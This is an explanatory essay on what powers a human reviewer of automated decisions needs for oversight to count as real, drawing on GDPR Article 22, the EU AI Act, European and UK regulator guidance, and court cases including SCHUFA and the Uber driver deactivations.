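# What powers a human overseer needs before review counts as real oversight

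## How review of an automated decision works, and what a reviewer can be allowed to do

Public bodies and companies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Human oversight of such decisions means that a person checks the software's output and can step in when it is wrong. Two European laws rely on this check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, and the AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about how much power the person needs for the check to count as real oversight.

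Suppose a family receives 800 euros from a benefits agency on the first of every month. In February the agency's software compares the income the parents declared with the wages their employers reported. One parent had received a single payment of overdue wages in January, and the software treats it as a permanent rise. It flags the family as probably ineligible, and the payment due on 1 March does not arrive. A caseworker looks at the file, perhaps just before the payment stops or perhaps two weeks later, and leaves the flag in place. In mid-April the parents file a formal objection. An objections officer rejects it at the end of August, after the family has missed six payments, or 4,800 euros. The parents go to court, and at the end of the following February a judge finds that they were entitled to the money all along. By then the family has missed 9,600 euros in payments and borrowed to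 pay the rent, and someone has to work out what, if anything, the agency owes beyond the arrears.

The caseworker, the objections officer and the judge are all reviewers, because each checks an automated output about an individual. The caseworker does first-line review, which happens routinely, whether or not the family complains. The officer and the judge do appeal review, which happens only because the parents contested the outcome. Appeal review misses everyone who did not understand the letter, let the deadline pass or gave up. First-line review can reach those people, but the caseworker usually works from the file alone, without the parents there to explain the January wages.

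### Five powers, and when each can still help

What a reviewer can do for the family depends on the powers that come with the job, and also on the date.

| Power | What the holder can do | When it can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Power to pause | Keep an output from taking effect until someone has reviewed it | Best before 1 March, when the family loses nothing; later, only for payments not yet due |
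| Power to reverse | Replace the system's outcome with another | At any stage, though each month of delay adds 800 euros to the loss |
| Power to compensate | Order restitution or payment for harm already done | Only once there is harm, so from 1 March onwards |
| Power to escalate | Send a suspected systemic fault to someone who must respond | From the first file in which a reviewer notices the wage error |
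| Power to suspend the system | Stop the system for all cases, not only the one under review | Before the next monthly run, for families whom the error has not yet reached |

The power to pause a decision loses value fastest as time passes. If the objections officer could restart the payments in mid-April while the objection was pending, the family would be short 1,600 euros at that point instead of 4,800 in August. But when a flag is correct, pausing means the agency keeps paying 800 euros a month that it must later reclaim, possibly from people who have already spent it.

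Reversing a decision and compensating for its harm are easy to confuse, because a good reversal often brings some money back. When the judge replaces "not eligible" with "eligible", the monthly payments resume. The family gets the 9,600 euros only if the new decision is backdated to the previous March or the judge can order restitution separately. A reversal does not cover the interest on the loan, so someone needs the power to compensate the family for it. Even compensation is a poor remedy if the family has lost its home in the meantime.

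The remaining two powers, escalation and suspension, concern people the reviewer has never met. If the same wage error has affected 300 families, a caseworker who reverses one decision leaves 299 wrong ones in place. A reviewer has the power to escalate only if the recipient has a duty to respond, so being able to email the IT department is not enough by itself. Suspending the software is quicker, but it stops the right flags along with the wrong ones. If the same software also approves new claims, suspension delays money to families who are waiting for it. An agency therefore has a legitimate reason not to give that power to every caseworker.

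One person need not hold all five powers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers halt or override individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Under this scheme, the caseworker could pause and reverse decisions, while a technical team and a compliance officer dealt with the wage error. Gaube and colleagues list interventions such as correcting an output, escalating a decision and redesigning the system, but not compensating people for past harm. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Dividing the powers makes this more likely if nobody checks that the layers work together.

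### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

The main European rule on such cases is Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has legal effects. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) describes the rule as working like a general ban, although its wording suggests a right that the parents would have to invoke. On this reading, a person must review the case before the decision is final unless an exception applies.

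There are three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision

- if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, as a lender might argue about instant credit;
- if EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards;
- if the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Under the exception for decisions that a law authorises, that law must provide the safeguards, and Article 22 does not list them. A benefits agency would most likely use this exception, so the family's claim to a human reviewer may depend on national legislation. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* treats all the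 exceptions together and is suitably cautious in saying that the safeguards "may include" a right to human intervention. Under any of the exceptions, a decision may be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only on narrow grounds and with safeguards in place.

Human review thus serves two purposes, as Levitina explains. Before the decision, it can take the case outside the ban, because the decision is no longer solely automated if the caseworker takes a real part in deciding before 1 March. After the decision, review is a safeguard that the person can ask for where an exception has permitted the automated decision. European data protection authorities have issued joint guidelines that apply the same standard to both, usually called meaningful human intervention. As Levitina describes the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision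 and must look at more than the system's output. If the caseworker merely applies the flag, the decision is still solely automated, though how much influence is enough has since become a question for the courts.

The first job also removes Article 22's safeguards, which apply only to solely automated decisions. Once the caseworker's part counts as meaningful, the family loses both the safeguards and the protection of the ban. They may still object under ordinary administrative law, but not under Article 22. Levitina adds that an organisation could take the same route to avoid telling people that automation was involved. A lax standard for "meaningful" therefore leaves the family with a weak early check and no claim under Article 22 to a later one.

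The text of Article 22 provides little basis for the five powers. It at least implies the power to reverse a decision, since a right to contest one makes little sense if nobody can reverse it. Review before the decision also works as a pause if the agency waits for it. But the Article does not settle whether the parents keep receiving the 800 euros while they contest the stop, who pays the loan interest, or what happens to the other 299 families.

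The wording of Article 22 may soon change, mainly for private companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), warned that the package could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. It welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because that text left Article 22 alone. The Council's later *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a working draft of 21 May, contains a new version of the Article and explains that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The draft keeps the right to human intervention. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance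 on Digital Omnibus*, talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the 2016 text applies.

### Power as one condition among four

A caseworker could hold all five powers and still approve the flag without properly checking it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can reliably serve that purpose if and only if four conditions hold.

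Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. All five powers are forms of it. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. A "reject flag" box on the caseworker's screen would be a pseudo-option if the payment software never read it. An option that is open for only a split second is hardly an option either. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think the ability to disregard the output and report problems to the provider might be enough. In the terms used above, that is a power to reverse plus something close to a power to escalate.

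Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to act well, which doesn't require perfect knowledge. The caseworker must be able to find out that the January wages were a one-off, and must know what each available step would do. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, but Sterz and colleagues point out that its list of requirements leaves out the input. In the family's case, the mistake lies in how the software handled an input.

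Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The work itself can also be discouraging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. This was a small workshop study, but a caseworker with a queue of flagged files would probably recognise the problem.

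Finally, having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Overseers can fail at this through ill will, but Sterz and colleagues also describe more ordinary failures. An overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. A manager who has to invite the strongest candidates and also watch for unfairness in the ranking has two duties that can conflict. A caseworker with targets for closing files would face a similar conflict.

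In practice, the four conditions can affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If caseworkers react in a similar way, taking away their power to act may also weaken their grasp of the case. This is a guess from a very different setting, but it is a reason not to treat powers as a formality to add after training.

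Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. An agency therefore cannot fairly blame the caseworker for a lapsed payment if the caseworker could not have stopped it from lapsing or could not have known about the wages.

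For the question of which powers a reviewer needs, however, the account stops short, and deliberately. Effectiveness comes in degrees, causal power has only to be "sufficient", and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given context. The AI Act does not close the gap. Article 14 requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to interrupt the system, but only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and its list of abilities does not include compensation. Five views compete to fill in what "sufficient" means for decisions about individuals:

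- Authority to change the decision is enough, provided that the reviewer is competent to use it.
- Authority counts only if it shapes outcomes, so a reviewer who in practice follows the system does not make the decision a human one.
- A reviewer must control the consequences, which means being able to stop the harm while the review runs and to repair what has already happened.
- Power must reach the system, because a fault that affects hundreds of families will outlast any number of corrections to single files.
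- No grant of power makes human review reliable, since people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and protection therefore has to come from somewhere else.

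## The view that authority to change the decision is enough

Most regulators that have defined real review require some version of the same thing, that a competent person with authority to change the decision consider the relevant data. By that test, the caseworker in the benefits example gave the family a real review if the caseworker understood the file, could have cancelled the flag, and looked at the evidence before leaving the flag in place, even if leaving it was a mistake. The test requires only one of the five powers, the power to reverse, although some regulators also want the review to happen before the decision takes effect, which in practice means a pause.

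### How the test spread

The restriction on solely automated decisions is older than the test. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that a French law of 1978 already barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. Much later, European regulators spelled out what a person has to contribute. Their guidelines, usually cited as WP251, are the source of the standard of meaningful human intervention. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, adopted them in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them in May 2018.

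The guidelines ask that the reviewer have authority and competence and look at all the relevant data. They also bar an organisation from avoiding Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". In one example, a person reviews a software recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding, so the decision is not solely automated. In another, a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", and the decision still counts as solely automated. The quoted phrase is ambiguous, since a reviewer may be able to influence results and never do so. Supporters of the authority test ask only whether the reviewer could have influenced the result.

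Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has turned the passage into a set of practical checks in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The first is competence, by which the AEPD means legal authority. In its example, a prisoner applies for parole, software predicts the risk of reoffending, and a judge decides. A prison officer who handles the case can't change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's presence adds no oversight.

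The other Spanish checks concern the reviewer's situation. Reviewers need training in the subject and in the system, so a doctor who reviews an automated diagnosis should come from the relevant specialty. They must be free from pressure, including subtle pressure from an organisation that has invested heavily in a system and doesn't want to hear that it is wrong. They also need a procedure for stepping in before the decision reaches the individual, along with the necessary information, tools and time. As an example of too little time, the AEPD imagines a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or 21 pages a minute.

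The United Kingdom put the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely open. It requires organisations to consider the part that profiling played and lets a minister specify which activities fall inside or outside the definition, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in a report for London's local councils, *Humans in the lead* (2026).

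More detail comes from the UK's data protection regulator, until recently the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft dated 31 March, the person involved should

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
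- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked. The law firm Slaughter and May sees more emphasis than before on the reviewer's capacity. The draft also requires the reviewer to be involved before the organisation applies the decision. A caseworker who opened the family's file two weeks after the missed payment would fail this requirement, however much authority they had.

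The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets out nearly the same criteria for review that a person requests after a solely automated decision. The reviewer must also consider any new evidence the person supplies, and the organisation normally has a month to act on the request.

None of this guidance was final by mid-November 2026. The ICO's consultation landing page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), keeps the previous version available until the regulator completes the new one, which the law firm Edwin Coe expected to happen during 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026). On 13 November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions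 as "forthcoming". Articles 22A to 22D apply regardless, so UK organisations must meet the statutory standard while the regulator's interpretation of it can still change.

California adopted a similar test under a different kind of law. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. These rules bind businesses, so they would not help a family in dispute with a Californian welfare agency. Outside Europe and America, guidance from ADGM, a financial free zone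 in Abu Dhabi, also calls for reviewers with "the authority and the competence to overturn the recommendation".

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that overseers can override its outputs and interrupt it. They must also be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias (too much trust in its output) and decide not to use it in a particular case. These requirements apply only as far as is proportionate. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

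Together, the two Articles close a gap in the GDPR test. A caseworker may have written authority to cancel a flag but work with software that offers no way to do it. Article 14 makes the supplier responsible for fixing this. A well-designed "cancel" button is also of little use if only a manager may press it, and Article 26(2) makes the agency responsible for fixing that. Article 26(2) also requires "support" for the overseer, which the European guidelines of 2018 did not include.

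The Act requires human oversight of the system, but not necessarily a human check of each decision. An agency could therefore comply with Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act also covers only AI systems, and a program that compares two income figures by a fixed rule may not be one, so the software that flagged the family could fall outside the Act.

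Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as deciding on public benefits, scoring credit and screening job applicants. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date that applies to a particular agency depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### Why regulators favour the test

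A regulator can apply the authority test before anyone is harmed. Before the first payment run, an inspector can read the caseworker's job description, look at the screen they use and ask who has to approve a cancelled flag. The European guidelines help by recommending that organisations record the degree and stage of human involvement in a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. A test based on results needs a history of decisions, some of which will already have hurt people.

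A regulator that waits for harm before acting can wait years. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically switching off drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were off, and Uber has appealed. A check on how an organisation has set up its reviews can cover many tools at once and doesn't require a record of past harm. In a letter of 8 August 2025, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the Dutch tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against Article 22.

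The test also suits very different kinds of work. A lender, a hospital and a benefits agency can each name the person who may change a decision and show what that person knows. The regulator need not set an acceptable error rate for loans or a minimum time for reviewing a medical scan. A more precise rule written for one sector would probably make no sense in another.

Perhaps most importantly, the authority test leaves the judgement to the reviewer. If the agency's software is right in 98 files out of 100, a careful caseworker will confirm nearly every flag. An inspector who looked only for disagreement could mistake this for rubber-stamping, and if the inspector insisted on more changes, the caseworker could comply only by changing correct decisions. The authority test avoids this problem because a reviewer who agrees with the machine after proper consideration has done the job. It also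 allows for the opposite of automation bias, a tendency to distrust software even when it is known to be more accurate than people.

### Authority that exists only on paper

The main objection is that a person can have the authority to overrule a system but be unable to use it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, discusses this at length. The regulator's final guidance, published in July, keeps the draft's four themes of people, technology and design, process, and governance. The accompanying announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), highlights time pressure and unclear systems as things that can affect a decision. The cases that follow come from the draft.

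Sometimes a person has the authority to change a decision, but nobody has explained how. For example, a manager might receive an automated email reporting that an employee is underperforming and see at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong employee. If the manager has never received instructions for changing anything in the system, the wrong person may still end up with a bad record.

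Hierarchy and fear of blame are harder to see from outside. In an organisation that is strongly hierarchical or punishes mistakes harshly, a reviewer may not feel free to contradict the software. A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag can blame the system, but one who cancels a correct flag is held responsible for the overpayment. The Dutch authority cites job centres in Poland, where staff rarely went against a profiling tool for fear of punishment. It concludes that an organisation should authorise reviewers to overrule the algorithm and not punish them for mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work.

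A reviewer's instructions can also conflict with the interests of the person whose case is under review. In another of the draft's examples, a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers could change any single decision, but not many of them. A benefits agency with a savings target could create the same conflict without a written instruction.

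Workload has a similar effect. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time per decision, because the right amount depends on context, but it says review becomes less meaningful as reviewers get less time. It warns about daily quotas and commercial targets, and describes content moderators on a large social network who typically get a few seconds for each item. These moderators can still decide either way, so in a narrow sense they have full authority.

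Numerical scores can also weaken an overseer's authority. In the draft's example, a recruiter interviews a candidate and concludes that they lack leadership qualities, while software has given the candidate 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. The recruiter is entitled to disagree, but a feeling from an interview is harder to defend to a colleague than a score, and the recruiter may begin to doubt that feeling.

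The regulators also differ over what a reviewer has to look at. In an example from the ICO's draft, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews that data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. In a similar example from the Dutch draft, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in later than colleagues, but the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day, which the clocking-in data would not have shown. The Dutch authority reads "all the relevant data" as potentially including facts the system never had, and it warns that a decision may remain solely automated if the review has no room for them. This matters to the family in the benefits example, because the wage record showed a payment in January and the caseworker needed to learn that it was overdue and would not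 recur. A reviewer who checked only the data behind the flag could satisfy the ICO's last criterion and miss the mistake.

Most of the Dutch cases are illustrations, so they show how authority can fail but not how often it does. British figures give some idea of the gap between reported and actual oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight at all. These answers are self-reported, and much of the organisations' AI use does not involve decisions about individuals. After speaking to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions and, according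 to a briefing published by Chambers, did not realise it. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that organisations are poor judges of whether their own staff have a real part in a decision.

### Requiring training, time and protection as well

Defenders of the authority test can reasonably reply that each obstacle has a remedy, which a regulator can demand along with the authority. The AEPD already asks about time, information and pressure. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires training and support. The Dutch draft suggests a confidential adviser, colleagues whom reviewers can ask for help, and shared responsibility for hard decisions. It also recommends that training cover how to reject an output and make clear that reviewers will not face reprisals for doing so.

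Courts can take such arrangements into account. Shoosmiths describes an Austrian ruling in which the judges considered whether decisions were solely automated. The factors that counted against finding that they were included training advisers to make independent assessments, having people routinely scrutinise results, keeping records, discussing outcomes with the people concerned and offering independent review. These measures make it likely that people will use their authority well, but none of them grants that authority.

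The reply successfully defends the practical standard, but it is inconsistent with the claim that authority is enough. Two caseworkers could have identical job descriptions that entitle them to cancel any flag. One might handle 12 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, with nearly 40 minutes for each, and be able to telephone the parents. The other might handle 150 files in the same time, at three minutes each, and have to write to a supervisor after every cancellation. If only the first provides real review, something other than authority must explain the difference.

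It is clearer to say that a reviewer needs authority, competence, information, time and protection than to say that the second caseworker has no "real" authority. The latter stretches "authority" to mean whatever a reviewer needs to do the job, which makes the claim that authority is enough empty. Listing the requirements separately brings the view close to the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, only one of which is causal power.

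The longer list is also harder to check in advance, which weakens one of the test's main attractions. An inspector can easily check training records and staffing levels before the system goes live, and can divide the expected number of files by the available hours. The Dutch authority recommends trying out the system with reviewers beforehand, partly to find out how long a decision takes and what knowledge they lack. Protection from blame is harder to check in advance. A policy can promise it, but staff will believe the promise only after someone has overruled the system, turned out to be wrong and kept their standing. Watching for this also has a drawback, as the Dutch authority notes, because monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm.

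How much regulators can ask for also depends on what organisations may do instead. In the EU, an agency whose caseworkers fall short of the standard comes back under the ban in Article 22, unless an exception applies, so it has a reason to pay for proper review. Shoosmiths points out that the 2025 Act removes much of this reason in the UK, where an organisation may now automate a significant decision and offer a human reviewer afterwards, provided it does not use sensitive data. Some incentive remains, because meaningful human involvement still spares the organisation the duties attached to solely automated decisions, such as explaining them and letting people contest them. But if proper early review takes 40 minutes a file, some British organisations will probably decide that full automation is cheaper, and their human reviewers would then see only the cases of people who ask for a review.

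## The view that authority counts only if it shapes outcomes

A caseworker who has three minutes for each file may have full authority to cancel a flag and still have no effect on who loses a benefit. On the second view, review counts as oversight only if the outcome depends in practice on the reviewer's judgement, so this caseworker's approval does not turn the software's decision into a human one. Formal authority is necessary but is weak evidence of oversight, and an organisation that relies on a human reviewer has to show what the reviewer contributed.

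European courts have developed this view in disputes over Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions that are solely automated. A company can try to avoid the Article by pointing to an employee who approved the output, or to another company that acted on it, and judges have had to decide when to accept that argument.

### A credit score that lenders almost always follow

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind their score and delete entries they considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lenders chose whom to accept. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse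 declined to act, so the applicant took the authority to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that, among lenders in general, a score below the required level led to a refusal in almost all cases, not on what any particular loan officer had done. The score counted as the decision even though a lender could in principle depart from it.

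The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. Applicants would have rights against the lender, which does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, but not against SCHUFA itself. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law authorised the scoring and provided adequate safeguards.

This reasoning also matters to public bodies. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) advises the Dutch government on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking. It reads SCHUFA as meaning that a score is in effect decisive when a bank nearly always follows it. But it does not treat every automated flag as a decision with significant effects, because the effort an ordinary check requires of people is normally not significant enough. A flag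 that only sends the family's file to a caseworker for a real check would therefore usually be unproblematic. If the software alone determines whether the family suffers consequences, the agency needs specific legislation that permits it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) also concludes from *SCHUFA* that a decision may remain solely automated even if the system's supplier and user have both met their oversight duties under the AI Act and the overseers know about automation bias. The *SCHUFA* test concerns what people do with the system's output, whereas those duties concern how organisations design and staff their oversight.

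Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under the Article. It also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

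### The Austrian job centre algorithm

In SCHUFA, one organisation produced the score and another acted on it. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a case involving a single public body.

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups with high, medium or low prospects. The groups were meant to guide the support people received, with the more expensive measures going mainly to the middle group. An adviser saw the result, could discuss it with the jobseeker and had the final say on the group. After a trial, the AMS planned to use the program nationwide from 2021.

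The data protection authority prohibited this in August 2020. The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court applied the simplest form of the authority test. It lifted the prohibition because the advisers made the final decision rather than the program.

On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set this ruling aside. It held that giving advisers the final say was not enough to take the program outside Article 22, because the calculated chances could still be the real decision if advisers relied heavily on them. It sent the case back for the lower court to establish how much the calculation would determine what advisers did.

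The Austrian ruling on trained advisers that Shoosmiths describes is probably relevant to this dispute. Most of the factors that counted in the employment service's favour, such as the advisers' training, are things an organisation can arrange before it uses a system. This suggests that judges can ask about a reviewer's influence before there is a long record of decisions, although they must then predict how advisers will behave.

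### What Uber could not prove about its risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a harder case for the authority test, because Uber had named the reviewers, described their procedure and given them the power to stop a decision.

Uber had sent four drivers messages saying it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final. Worker Info Exchange brought the case in support of members of a British drivers' union and a driver based in Portugal. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them without meaningful human intervention.

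Uber replied that the software was only the first step. A program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud. Members of Uber's operational risk team then investigated, and protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that deactivation required two employees to agree. Either of them could therefore have kept the account open.

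In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) discuss that ruling and two others from the same month, one on Uber's handling of its drivers' data and the other on the ride-hailing company Ola. They considered the judgments the first in which a court recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. But Article 22 did not apply to the drivers accused of fraud, because the court accepted the risk team's involvement as meaningful.

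The Court of Appeal overturned this finding on 4 April 2023. For three of the four drivers, it held that Uber had taken the decision solely by automated means. Uber had described its general procedure but had not shown what people had contributed to these particular decisions. The court identified several gaps:

- Uber did not explain how the employees' work had influenced the decisions.
- It did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.
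- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them another opportunity to put their side.

The court concluded that the intervention had not been "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) notes that the employees worked remotely from an office in Krakow. A remote review can be more than symbolic, since an employee in Krakow can telephone a driver in London. If nobody called, the team may have had little evidence beyond the company's own data. A driver whom the software flagged for a suspected detour to raise the fare could have explained that a road was closed.

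The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute this. The court found that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. Uber had followed the software's fraud signal in this case too, so the court did not require a reviewer to reject the software's signal.

The interview is still fairly weak evidence of influence, because a reviewer can hold one after the outcome is settled and the driver would have no way of knowing. The court's approach is more likely to catch an organisation that has no evidence of review than one that reviews decisions only as a formality but documents them well. Even so, the court asked for more than the district court, which had accepted a description of how the team was supposed to work.

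The two rulings also differ in who must provide the proof. Drivers cannot see what happens in a company's risk department, so a rule requiring them to prove that nobody had thought about their case would be almost impossible to satisfy. Uber could have produced case notes or had an employee explain the evidence. In its 2024 advice, the Dutch data protection authority similarly asks that the official handling a case understand how the automated process shapes the final decision, and that the organisation be able to account for this, so that the person affected can put up a defence in court.

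Jacob Turner, a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, stresses in his note for Fountain Court that the appeal judges rejected Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop". The judges also ruled that the three drivers had a right to information about how Uber had reached its decisions. Uber had refused to provide it, arguing that the details were trade secrets and could help people evade its fraud checks. The court thought a complete refusal was disproportionate because an unexplained dismissal affected a driver so badly.

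Uber did not supply what the court had ordered. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the district court held Uber liable for 584,000 euros in penalty payments, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests. The penalty was for disobeying the order and was not based on the income the drivers had lost.

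### Prices, rides and fraud scores

The Court of Appeal decided two related cases on the same day, one brought by six Uber drivers and the other by three Ola drivers. The cases concerned smaller decisions that software makes routinely, such as which driver gets a ride and how much it pays. The union's lawyer, Anton Ekker, lists calculating fraud probability scores among the processes the court treated as automated decisions under Article 22.

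A single badly paid ride would hardly affect a driver significantly, so the court looked at Uber's pricing system as a whole. Uber applied the system to every passenger, and the successive decisions together determined what a driver could earn. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate work. Ola had to provide information about its fraud probability scores and the earnings profiles it used when allocating rides.

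No employee could sensibly approve each fare before a passenger gets into the car. A manager might have authority over the pricing system, which would satisfy a test based only on authority, but that manager would have no part in deciding the fare for any particular ride. The influence test more realistically treats the fare as set by software, so the company has to show that an exception to Article 22 applies.

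Uber may have to argue this again in a collective action. In its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation Stichting WIE International claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation break Article 22 and that no exception covers them. It wants Uber to stop using them and to compensate drivers in seven countries. The foundation commissioned a provisional estimate, which found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch data set had ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of 7,508 euros a year. A court has yet to test these figures.

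### The fine for having no reviewer

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for a different failure from the one in the 2023 rulings. The authority found that no person had taken part in the decisions at all. It decided on the fine on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later, and the European Data Protection Board's summary followed in October.

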